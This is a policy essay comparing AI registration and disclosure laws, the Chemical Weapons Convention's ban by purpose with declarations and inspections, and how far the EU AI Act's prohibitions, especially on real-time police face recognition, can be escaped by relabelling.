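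The law punishes false statements and broken promises, while none of the city registers has such penalties. But developers write their own promises, and a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The emergency office also has no power to block a model, so the design depends on journalists, customers and legislators reading the framework and recognizing that it is weak.

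New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Both laws could be short-lived. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, the Trump administration has sought to override state AI laws and in March 2026 urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

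### The EU database and the provider's own judgment

The EU's register has the widest reach of these designs, because it covers both private companies and public bodies, regardless of model size. The Commission runs the database, which includes high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit. Providers must register themselves as well as their systems. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

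A system in a listed area does not always count as high-risk, however. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, the provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must be able to point to at least one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human judgment unless a person properly reviews it.
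- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, is always high-risk.

The maker of a recruiting tool that converts CVs into a standard layout can reasonably claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. A tool that ranks applicants doesn't qualify, because ranking them is profiling. A tool that highlights "relevant experience" in each CV is harder to classify. Its maker may call this preparatory work, although a recruiter with 400 applications will probably read the highlighted ones first. The maker decides whether the tool is exempt, and has a financial reason to decide that it is, because the exemption removes the duties on documentation, testing and human oversight.

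The provider must still document its classification decision and register the system, which lets others find the decision. Without a database entry, national authorities would have to learn of the system some other way. They can use the database to choose which systems to check, examine any they suspect are misclassified, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

In November 2025 the Commission nonetheless proposed to drop registration for these self-exempted systems, as part of a package to simplify the Act. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this. The European Union's final text keeps registration, which it calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the form. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*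 records the vote in Parliament as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The amendment shortened the entry by deleting the list of member states where the provider sells the system and the short summary of why the provider considers it not to be high-risk. An entry still shows the product's name, its purpose and the condition the provider relies on. A journalist who looks up the highlighting tool will learn that its maker calls it preparatory work, but not why. National authorities may demand the full assessment, so this part of the register is now more useful to officials than to the public.

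The same law postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In practice, registration will probably be delayed too, because the law postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk, although it did not postpone the article on registration itself.

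Even then, the database will start with gaps. The Act exempts a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its maker significantly changes the design. Under the European Union's amending law, one unit sold before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unregistered for years if it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of older systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

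This timetable counts against the claim that registers adapt faster than bans. The ban on apps that make fake nude images took just over four months to go from publication to application, and the Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules in the same Act will first apply almost three years later. A registration duty could have come sooner, since filling in a form doesn't require technical standards, but the EU tied it to high-risk systems, whose other rules do.

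### Whether officials could run a register

Guha and colleagues doubt that governments can carry out many of the proposals for disclosure and registration. (They use "disclosure" only for information given to the public, and "registration" for information given to the government.) Their objections concern what disclosers can know, what officials can check and whom a registration rule would cover.

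Some rules require information that developers may be unable to provide. Under American federal guidelines, agencies should outline a project's potential impacts in advance, but developers may not be able to foresee them. Other proposals require an explanation of each prediction, but researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model is interpretable. A large platform may also make millions of predictions a day. A strict requirement to explain predictions could push developers towards a less accurate model because it is easier to explain.

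Checking the information is also expensive. Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, which American regulators long ago stopped sampling at random. Government auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Disclosure works better in the stock market, where shareholders can sue over false statements, analysts explain the documents, and investors who dislike what they read can sell. Few people affected by an algorithm have any of those advantages.

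The US government's record of disclosing its own AI use is discouraging. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published one, and the border agency at first left out its face scanning of travellers. An earlier attempt by outsiders to compile an inventory had taken about thirty Stanford students more than a year. The agencies were under a direct order from the president and had no trade secrets to protect from competitors, so private firms may well do worse.

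It is hard to decide which models a register should include because there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Officials could use size instead, but size goes out of date as a proxy, as o1-mini showed, and developers can design around a threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, for example, Nvidia made slower ones that fell below the limit. A broad rule would cover more models than officials could read about. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, held over 120,000 when Guha and colleagues wrote, and has since passed a million.

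Penalties may not make companies comply if officials don't enforce them. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must report their results to a federal database or risk fines of thousands of dollars a day, yet almost 55% of trials in one sample broke the rules, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone. Guha and colleagues also fear that heavy registration requirements would favour large companies and burden the independent researchers who have supplied much of what the public knows about AI models.

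Hadfield's proposal meets some of these objections because developers would report only what they have done and what they already know. They would not have to make forecasts or explain how the model produces its outputs. Her article is not a reply to Guha and colleagues, though Tino Cuéllar helped write both their critique and the 2023 registry proposal.

She also sets the threshold differently, at the point beyond which the government has no knowledge of its own. Initially, that is just above GPT-4, the largest model available in 2023. Because the threshold isn't meant to mark where danger begins, the lack of a measure of risk matters less. It also keeps hobbyists' models off the list. She expects the threshold to move and accepts that smaller models may turn out to need regulation. But if officials lowered it to include them, the number of entries would grow quickly and the problem of volume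 would return.

Hadfield proposes penalties for commercial buyers who fail to check registration. These would help catch developers that never registered, including foreign ones, without requiring many inspectors. They would not catch a developer that lied when registering, because buyers check only that the entry exists. She also proposes penalties for fraud, but someone would still have to detect it.

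The two sides recommend similar remedies on that point. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private firms to check whether AI developers meet government targets. Guha and colleagues favour auditors, with rules to keep them independent of the companies they audit, and warn that the auditing profession is still new.

Guha and colleagues prefer to close the information gap with adverse event reporting, in which companies tell regulators when a system has caused harm, as makers of medical devices already do. This requires less prediction than an impact assessment, and SB 53's incident reports are an early version of it. But it doesn't replace a register, because, as they acknowledge, regulators need to know when two reports concern the same system, and registration provides the names. They also cite evidence that hedge funds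 misreported less once they had to register. Incident reporting still depends on somebody recognising the harm, so a search that discouraged someone from marching might never be reported.

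## Chemical weapons and the case for a ban by purpose with declarations

The third position combines parts of the other two. Its supporters would forbid certain purposes, whatever the tool, and would require those who hold the relevant technology to declare it so that inspectors can check. Their model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. Many of the chemicals it covers, like AI, have ordinary uses. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics.

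Earlier treaties had shown how easily a narrow ban fails. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments outlawed projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gases. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine in their trenches and let the wind carry the gas. A cylinder is not a projectile, so the attack circumvented the declaration, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* explains. This was definitional evasion, since the soldiers changed the container and kept the gas. (The conference had also banned poison in general, so the attack was hardly lawful.)

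The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned chemical warfare by any method but let countries keep making and storing the weapons. Most countries read the protocol as a promise not to use gas first, according to Costanzi's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (2023).

### A ban that names no chemical

In Article I of the Convention, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, each state promises never "under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or use chemical weapons, or to transfer them to anyone. Each state also agrees not to prepare to use them or help others do what the treaty forbids, and it must destroy any it has. The words "under any circumstances" remove the old right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

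Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the type and quantity fit the purpose. This rule is called the *general purpose criterion*.

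The treaty lists four kinds of permitted purpose:

- Peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine.
- Protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, for example testing gas masks.
- Military purposes that do not rely on poisoning people. A rocket fuel may be toxic, but armies burn it to move the rocket.
- Law enforcement, including riot control.

A use ban normally names what it prohibits and leaves everything else lawful. Article II instead defines the purposes it allows and, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out, never defines "chemical weapons purposes". The treaty therefore prohibits making any compound to poison people, even one that no negotiator had heard of in 1992.

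Intentions are hard to prove, so the condition on type and quantity matters a great deal. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify having a few grams of nerve agent. If inspectors find a tonne, the laboratory fails the condition whatever its director intends, because nobody needs that much to test masks. The definition also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, even if their owner stores them separately.

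The exception for law enforcement is the least tidy part of the treaty. It lets police use tear gas on a crowd at home, but soldiers break the treaty if they use the same gas as a method of warfare. In 2021 the member states decided that the exception does not cover aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as opioids.

The treaty binds only states, so Article VII requires each state to make the same conduct a crime in its own law, which can reach a cult or a company. Britain did so in its Chemical Weapons Act 1996. India's statute, which Indian Kanoon's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) reproduces, repeats the purpose test and applies to Indian citizens abroad and to the foreign branches of Indian companies. But the OPCW (2026) reported in March that 131 of the 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures, while 36 had only some of them and 26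 had either no such law or had sent no information. Prosecutors in nearly a third of member states may therefore lack part of the law they need to charge someone.

### What states declare and what inspectors visit

Inspectors can't visit every factory that handles poisonous chemicals, so the Convention has three lists, called schedules, that determine what governments must report and where inspectors go. The schedules group chemicals mainly by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the schedules, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

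A fourth group covers factories that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment might also be able to make listed ones. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for businesses, gives the rules for routine inspections:

| Group | Typical contents | Inspectors may visit a declared site if | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
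|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | It produces any | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals with limited commercial use | It exceeds 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and ingredients that industry uses in bulk | It produces more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
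| Other organic chemicals | Products of adaptable plants | It produces more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The threshold for declaration is often lower than the threshold for inspection. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the duty to declare begins above 30 tonnes a year. For unlisted organic chemicals, the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the declaration threshold at 200 tonnes for a whole site, or 30 tonnes for a plant making a single chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

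Companies report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. Other member states can ask for the list of declared sites, but the public has no such right. In the terms used for AI disclosure rules, this is disclosure to officials, much closer to Hadfield's confidential registry than to Amsterdam's website.

The declarations also give fairly little detail. The British guide warns companies that inspectors arrive with little or no knowledge of the site's manufacturing processes, because nobody has declared them, and advises starting with a clear briefing. Routine visits are cooperative. In *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, the OPCW explains that its inspectors verify the contents of declarations and "do not adopt an investigative approach".

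Under the treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating may ask the OPCW for a *challenge inspection* of any place in that state's territory, declared or not. The accused state may not refuse, but a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the request. Inspectors give 12 hours' notice and may stay for 84 hours.

### A phosgene plant and a chlorine plant

Phosgene is the first chemical in India's version of Schedule 3, the National Authority CWC's *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3*. If a company makes 29 tonnes of phosgene a year and sells it all to plastics manufacturers, its government doesn't have to declare the site. The government must give the OPCW national figures for phosgene, but these don't identify the factory.

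The next year the company plans to make 31 tonnes, two more than before. Under the part of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* that governs Schedule 3, the government must now declare the site's name, owner and address, the plant's main activities, the purpose of the phosgene and the approximate amount. The amount is declared as a range, in this case 30 to 200 tonnes. The plant is still not subject to routine inspection at this level of production.

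At 201 tonnes, the site becomes eligible for OPCW inspection. The OPCW selects sites at random, with weights based on geography and what it knows about each site. Inspectors would check that the plant's activities matched its declaration and look in particular for Schedule 1 chemicals. They would need the government's agreement to read records or see other parts of the site.

Inspectors may never visit a given Schedule 3 or unlisted-chemical site. A country can receive at most 20 inspections a year of the two kinds of site combined, or three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites if that is fewer. A country with 100 such sites could have up to eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 could have up to 20. At that rate, even if all 1,000 sites were eligible, each would be inspected on average once every 50 years.

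None of these numbers changes what is legal. If the manager of the 29-tonne plant sets aside one tonne to fill artillery shells, that tonne immediately becomes a chemical weapon, even though nobody has declared it and no inspection is due. Another company can lawfully make 10,000 tonnes for plastics. A firm might also build two plants that each make 29 tonnes and, on a natural reading of the annex, have nothing to declare, but any chemical weapon it made would still be illegal.

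Chlorine is an even clearer case because it isn't on any schedule. It isn't an organic chemical either, so the rules for unlisted organic chemicals don't apply. A factory could make 100,000 tonnes a year without having to declare it to the OPCW. Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same gas is a chemical weapon if soldiers load it into a bomb.

The Convention's schedules don't list chlorine, but its prohibition on using toxic chemicals to harm people covers it. Even informed writers can confuse the two. Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, cites chlorine as a harmful chemical that the Convention doesn't cover, though she adds that the treaty forbids using any toxic chemical solely to harm people.

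The same division could be useful for AI. The Convention's thresholds determine only who must report and where inspectors focus, so an error in setting one doesn't legalise a weapon. Legislators, by contrast, often treat everything below a threshold as exempt from the rule.

### The record since 1997

The treaty's biggest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and had destroyed all of it by July 2023, when the United States dismantled its last sarin-filled rocket in Kentucky. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. Algorithm registers have produced no comparable result, though none has required its members to destroy anything.

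In Syria the treaty was much less successful. In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under pressure from the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Convention and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of agents and ingredients, all of which had been destroyed by January 2016. But chemical attacks continued, most of them with chlorine, which Syria could still obtain for ordinary uses. Sarin also killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

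Costanzi nonetheless considers Syria perhaps the clearest evidence that the treaty works. He cites figures from the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, which counted 38 attacks and 1,444 deaths before Syria joined, and 311 attacks and 517 deaths afterwards. Average deaths per attack fell from 38 to fewer than two.

Most of that fall comes from one event. If Ghouta killed at least 1,200 people, the other attacks before Syria joined killed fewer than 250, or at most about seven each. The later attacks were less deadly even than these, which makes sense if the government had lost most of its sarin and was using chlorine instead. The figures can't separate the effect of the treaty from that of the threat of American air strikes or the course of the war. But a ban backed by declarations didn't stop a government that was willing to break it, and that government turned mainly to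 a chemical it didn't have to declare.

Syria's declaration was also false. OPCW staff asked about gaps in it for more than eleven years and consistently reported that it was neither accurate nor complete. The agency's investigators blamed Syria's armed forces for chemical attacks in four reports and the Islamic State group in one. In 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. This was the first time they had punished a member in this way, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

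Inspectors questioned Syria's declarations for a decade, but they learned more from the much better access they gained only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. By early 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and collected over 6,000 documents. In January 2026 they went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had reportedly ended up in a local scrapyard on 24 December. The new government promised to investigate, and in July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, as Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

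As of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997, in Syria or anywhere else, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had instead sent the OPCW on improvised missions to several countries, including Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine. In March 2026 France and other members made a formal request for clarification, a milder procedure under the same article as challenge inspections.

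The OPCW attributes the improvised missions to the nature of today's threats and notes that the treaty's drafters worked in a different political environment. Governments may also fear the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a demand for an inspection in return. The agency can't act for them because the treaty doesn't let its staff start an investigation, as its head told members in an October 2025 speech. An unused power may still deter some cheating, but we can't tell from this record whether it does.

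Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War, are better evidence for banning chemical weapons by purpose instead of by list. In March 2018 attackers used one to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in England. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent. Novichoks were not on any schedule at the time. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, a state could have stockpiled them lawfully until 2019, when members amended the schedules for the first time, but the general purpose criterion already made them illegal. Some Novichoks and their ingredients are still unlisted, according to Costanzi, so governments don't automatically have to declare them.

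The lists can also be too broad. Inspectors visit textile factories because their flame retardants belong to a listed chemical family, even though those flame retardants don't appear to be useful for making nerve agents. The United States has proposed simplifying the checks on that family. Listing chemicals too broadly wastes inspectors' time, but it doesn't ban factories from using the flame retardants.

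The war in Ukraine tests the law-enforcement exception. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* says that Ukraine has reported over 10,000 breaches by Russia since 2022. Russia denies the breaches. OPCW laboratories have found tear gas in samples from the front. If soldiers used it against Ukrainian troops, they used a chemical that police forces around the world buy openly, and only the purpose made its use illegal.

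The treaty works least well against groups that are not states. On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had made the sarin itself. The Convention was not yet in force, but its declarations would hardly have helped, because a group making weapons in secret would not declare its laboratory. Criminal law, customs checks and police work are the parts of the system that can reach such a group.

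### What AI-aided chemistry changes

In October 2024 the OPCW held a conference on AI in Rabat, Morocco. Heydenrych, who described it for a chemists' magazine, thought its most important message was that openly available AI tools can help people with limited knowledge of chemistry make substances that previously required experts. AI can also help discover kinds of compounds that aren't on the treaty's lists. General-purpose models have become far more capable since then.

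New compounds are the easier problem for a ban by purpose, because a new poison intended as a weapon is already illegal. But until it is added to the treaty's schedules, customs officers won't be looking for it and companies won't know to report it. Listing it depends on experts noticing the danger and governments agreeing to act, which took decades for the Novichoks.

Wider access to expertise, or capability diffusion, is harder to deal with because better definitions don't reduce the number of people able to break the law. It affects the treaty where its inspections are weakest. The Schedule 3 thresholds are in tonnes, which is the right scale for a state equipping an army, but a small group would need far less. The OPCW acknowledges that people could make chemical weapons in purpose-built laboratories or even at home.

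AI advice doesn't supply the ingredients, however. Someone still has to buy, store and handle them, which gives sellers a chance to notice. In February 2025, participants at an OPCW workshop in Nairobi agreed on draft "know your customer" guidelines to help chemical suppliers check buyers. The guidelines are aimed mainly at smaller companies and countries with few resources. These checks are also a form of disclosure, since the buyer must explain a purchase to the seller. They may be more useful against a small group than a declaration from a large factory.

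The OPCW's statements on AI have so far described preparations more than conclusions. A temporary working group began in January 2025 with a one-year mandate, met three times that year and was due to report by March 2026. In June 2025 the OPCW and the Chinese government held a workshop in Shanghai on AI's growing effect on chemical safety and security. It was the agency's first training programme devoted to AI. A second workshop followed in Hangzhou in September 2026. There a Chinese vice minister, quoted in People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026), offered to help developing countries acquire digital skills.

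Campaigners want the agency to move faster. Kiyaei and Roul (2025), in *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, told member states that AI risks were "advancing faster than existing oversight mechanisms can adapt". Their statement lists possible dangers, including automated miniature laboratories and software that designs new chemicals, but does not estimate how likely they are.

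The same technology could also help inspectors. Heydenrych suggests that AI could examine satellite images and flag unusual sales of ingredients, which would let the OPCW concentrate on risky activity instead of relying on lists. She reports that about 70 per cent of data on imports and exports can't be verified. If software searched such data for suspicious patterns, many of the errors would carry over into its results.

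Lack of money may be a more immediate limit. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) wrote in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, putting that work at risk.

### How far the comparison holds for software

A rule for face recognition modelled on Article II might make it illegal to hold a face-matching system unless the system serves a permitted purpose, such as unlocking a device or checking staff passes, and its type and scale fit that purpose. The police force that called its tool "photo search" could not avoid such a rule by renaming it. The EU's 2026 rule on image generators already partly follows this design, since it depends on a system's purpose and safeguards.

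The quantity is harder to identify, because one copy of the software can search one face or a million. The best equivalent is probably the collection of photographs it searches. A force with 400 employees needs 400 faces to control its doors, so if an inspector finds three million driving-licence photographs attached to the system, the declared purpose isn't believable. But the force could connect to another agency's database to identify a marcher and disconnect afterwards, and the inspector would find only the 400 faces.

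Chemicals are much easier to track than software. Making phosgene takes a plant with tanks and pipes, and chemical agents often leave residues, which the OPCW can look for by sending environmental samples to 29 approved laboratories in 24 countries. Anyone can copy a program in seconds without a factory and delete it without leaving any physical residue. Training the largest AI models is a partial exception because it requires data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and a limit such as SB 1047's 10^26 operations works a little like a tonnage threshold. Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one.

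Governments also had less reason to keep chemical weapons by the 1990s. Trained soldiers had masks and protective suits, the wind could blow gas back at the attacker, and the leading military powers had other ways to destroy a target. It may therefore be wrong to credit the wording of Article II with the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of these weapons. Syria's government still found chlorine useful and kept using it. Police likewise find face recognition useful, and it is getting better.

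The Convention's exception for law enforcement creates a further difficulty, because police work is what people most want to restrict in face recognition. A purpose rule would have to distinguish finding a kidnapped child from identifying protesters, although the same officer might do both with the same camera on the same afternoon. That distinction is harder to draw than the one between using a chemical to treat water and using it to gas a town.

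Arms-control researchers reply that dual use was also expected to be the obstacle to banning chemical weapons. In *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Standfield (2021) argues that the Convention avoided the problem of defining a weapon by focusing on effects and intentions. She is discussing outer space, where almost any satellite could ram another and critics say that nobody can define a space weapon. She adds that the Convention's negotiators gained industry's support by consulting companies and protecting their secrets. She doesn't claim that the Convention is an exact model for other technologies.

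Her argument is persuasive about definitions but weaker on verification. She suggests that space would need less intrusive checks than the Convention's and that sharing information could build trust. That seems less promising for software, because outsiders can't observe it as they can satellites or chemicals.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the purpose, powers, governance and cases of non-compliance of international agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. It draws lessons for AI about robust verification, adapting to rapid technological change, balancing transparency against security, and giving countries reasons to join. The paper treats the Convention as one source of ideas among several, which is easier to defend than copying it whole.

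The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, may be a closer precedent for software than the chemical treaty. Germs can multiply from a small sample in an ordinary laboratory, so they are harder to count than tonnes of phosgene, just as a program is hard to count when anyone can copy it. The convention also bans by purpose, but it has no comparable system of declarations and inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years.

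## Whether the EU AI Act's prohibitions can be escaped by relabelling

Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act apply only if several conditions hold at once, so a company or police force that avoids one condition avoids the ban. Whether relabelling works depends on a few words and on how strictly authorities and courts read them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lists the purposes it allows, so renaming a chemical does not help its owner avoid the ban.

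The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how it interprets the wording of the prohibitions, with examples of what each one does and doesn't cover. They came out two days after the bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a web page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, they have been available in all the EU's official languages only since 29 July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

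### The words that carry each ban

The table shows the words that do most of the work in each ban, with one of the Commission's examples on each side. Every example assumes that the other conditions hold. (The July 2026 amendment added two bans on sexual imagery, which the table omits.)

| Point | Key words | Just inside the ban | Just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | "significant harm" | A wellbeing chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water, when heart attacks are foreseeable | A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit, with some passing discomfort |
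| (b) Exploiting age, disability or hardship | "significant harm" | A system that exploits older people's reduced mental capacity to sell them deceptive investments | A bank that uses clients' age to protect vulnerable ones, within financial law |
| (c) Social scoring | "unrelated" contexts or "disproportionate" treatment | A life insurer that sets premiums from unrelated bank spending data | A motor insurer that charges more because a device in the car records speeding |
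| (d) Predicting crime | "solely" | Police software that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, car and marital status | Software that helps detectives assess two robbery suspects who discussed buying arms |
| (e) Building face databases | "untargeted" | A company that copies every face it finds on social media | A search for pictures of one particular criminal |
| (f) Reading emotions | "workplace and education institutions" | A call centre that tracks its employees' anger | A call centre that tracks its customers' anger |
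| (g) Sorting people by bodily data | "race", "political opinions" and other listed traits | Software that claims to deduce race from a voice | Software that sorts people by skin or eye colour |
| (h) Live identification by police | "real-time" | Matching the faces of everyone who enters a concert | Searching the recording afterwards for someone who caused an incident |

The word "significant" keeps ordinary advertising and minor annoyances out of points (a) and (b). The Act doesn't define it, so the European Commission suggests looking at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. In the Commission's examples, the ban may cover a companion app that imitates human feelings if it makes users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour, but it doesn't cover a similar app that makes users more engaged without putting them at serious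 risk.

The maker of the first app would gain little from calling it entertainment, because the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harmful effect. It would do better to dispute the harm, since an authority has to show that serious harm is reasonably likely and that the app is a plausible cause, and something else may have caused a user's depression. In enforcing these two points, proof is probably a bigger obstacle than relabelling.

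Social scoring is hard to disguise. A public body can't escape the ban by buying scores from another organisation. It also can't escape by having an official make the final decision if the score still plays a sufficiently important part in that decision. When an authority investigates, the Commission expects the provider and the deployer to show that the scoring is justified.

The ban covers predictions that a person will commit a crime if they rely "solely" on profiling. A police force might try to avoid it by adding one token fact to a profile, but the European Commission says that any additional elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". A force may lawfully score a neighbourhood for crime, but it may not then use that score to rate a resident on profiling alone.

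Even so, much prediction remains lawful. In one of the Commission's examples, a judge deciding whether to detain an accused person before trial uses a risk tool trained on data about age group, income and employment. The tool, which resembles the American risk-scoring program COMPAS, falls outside the ban because it supports a human assessment that already rests on facts about a crime. But other people can't easily tell how much the judge relies on the score.

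A company might try to avoid the word "untargeted" by collecting faces one group at a time, first students, then nurses, until it has nearly everyone's. The Commission would treat this as untargeted if the end result is functionally the same as untargeted collection. A larger gap is that the ban covers creating or expanding a database but not keeping one, so a company that had collected billions of faces by February 2025 can keep them without breaking the ban. Data protection law still applies to that collection.

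The European Commission says employers can't escape the ban on reading emotions at work by claiming to measure "attitudes" instead. It counts job applicants as being in the workplace, and it doesn't accept burnout detection as a medical exception. A call centre may use the technology to train its staff, but only if the results don't reach human resources or affect anyone's promotion. An inspector would find that condition hard to check, because the software is the same whoever receives the results.

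Smile detection is an even harder case. According to the Commission, a system that counts how often a broadcaster's presenters smile does not recognise emotions, but one that infers from the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy does. A shop could therefore install a smile counter at its tills and leave the manager to decide who is unhappy. This is much the same workaround as the imaginary police force's photo search. The Commission says that the ban covers expressions when they are used to infer emotions, but its examples don't settle whether the ban applies when a person does the inferring.

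Point (g) seems the easiest to avoid. It bans software that claims to work out someone's race from their voice, but not software that sorts people by skin colour, which a customer could readily use instead. The definition also excludes sorting by clothes and accessories, including scarves and crosses, because these aren't bodily data. An operator could therefore learn a good deal about religion from a camera system that counts headscarves without breaching this ban. Discrimination and data protection law may still prevent the operator from acting on that information.

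### A match after ten minutes and a match after six hours

Point (h) has the most elaborate defence against evasion. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the definition of a real-time system includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". The European Commission's *Recital 17*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, adds that police must not be able to get around the rules by building in minor delays. It contrasts live or near-live video with material recorded before anyone used the matching system. The Future of Privacy Forum describes telling the two apart as a fact-based inquiry, so no fixed number of minutes separates them.

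The European Commission says in its guidelines that, as a rule of thumb, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them.

Suppose a march ends with a two-hour rally in a square. A police camera records a woman's face at 3.00 pm, and the software returns her name at 3.10. The match is real-time despite the ten-minute wait, because she is probably still in the square and an officer could stop her. If police run the same footage at 9.00 pm, when everybody has gone home, the match is delayed, or "post" in the Act's terms.

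If the camera is on a street along the route, the woman may be half a kilometre away ten minutes after she passes it. The Commission doesn't say whether "the place" then means that stretch of pavement or the march. The match is delayed on the first reading, because she has left, and real-time on the second, because she is still there.

The broader reading makes more sense. The Commission describes real-time systems as a means of reacting quickly and following people's movements, and police could do both with identifications made ten minutes after filming. On the narrower reading, a police force could escape the ban by pointing its cameras at people who keep walking. At a railway ticket barrier, a delay of one minute might be enough, but the preamble rules out using such minor delays to avoid the ban.

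Using photographs instead of video doesn't necessarily avoid the ban either. The Commission says that an officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database may break it, depending on the circumstances.

The two matches have very different legal consequences. The 3.10 match is illegal unless it meets one of Article 5's exceptions and the police have followed the procedure for using it. Simply attending a march meets none of the exceptions. The 9.00 match is a high-risk use, and Article 26(10) sets the special duties for it:

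- In a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, police must ask a judge or an authority with binding powers for permission, either beforehand or within 48 hours.
- They must limit each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and record it in the police file.
- They may not search in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a particular missing person.
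- They may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the strength of the match alone.
- They must report their use to two regulators every year.

Under an exception to the first duty, police don't need permission for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Naming an unknown person in a recording will often count as initial identification, so a judge may never review the cases that matter most to marchers.

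None of these duties applies yet. The Commission's guidelines give a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment moved it to 2 December 2027, and police forces with older systems may have until August 2030. For now, a force that waits six hours avoids the Act's ban and faces no special duties under it. Police must still obey EU data protection law, which allows them to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

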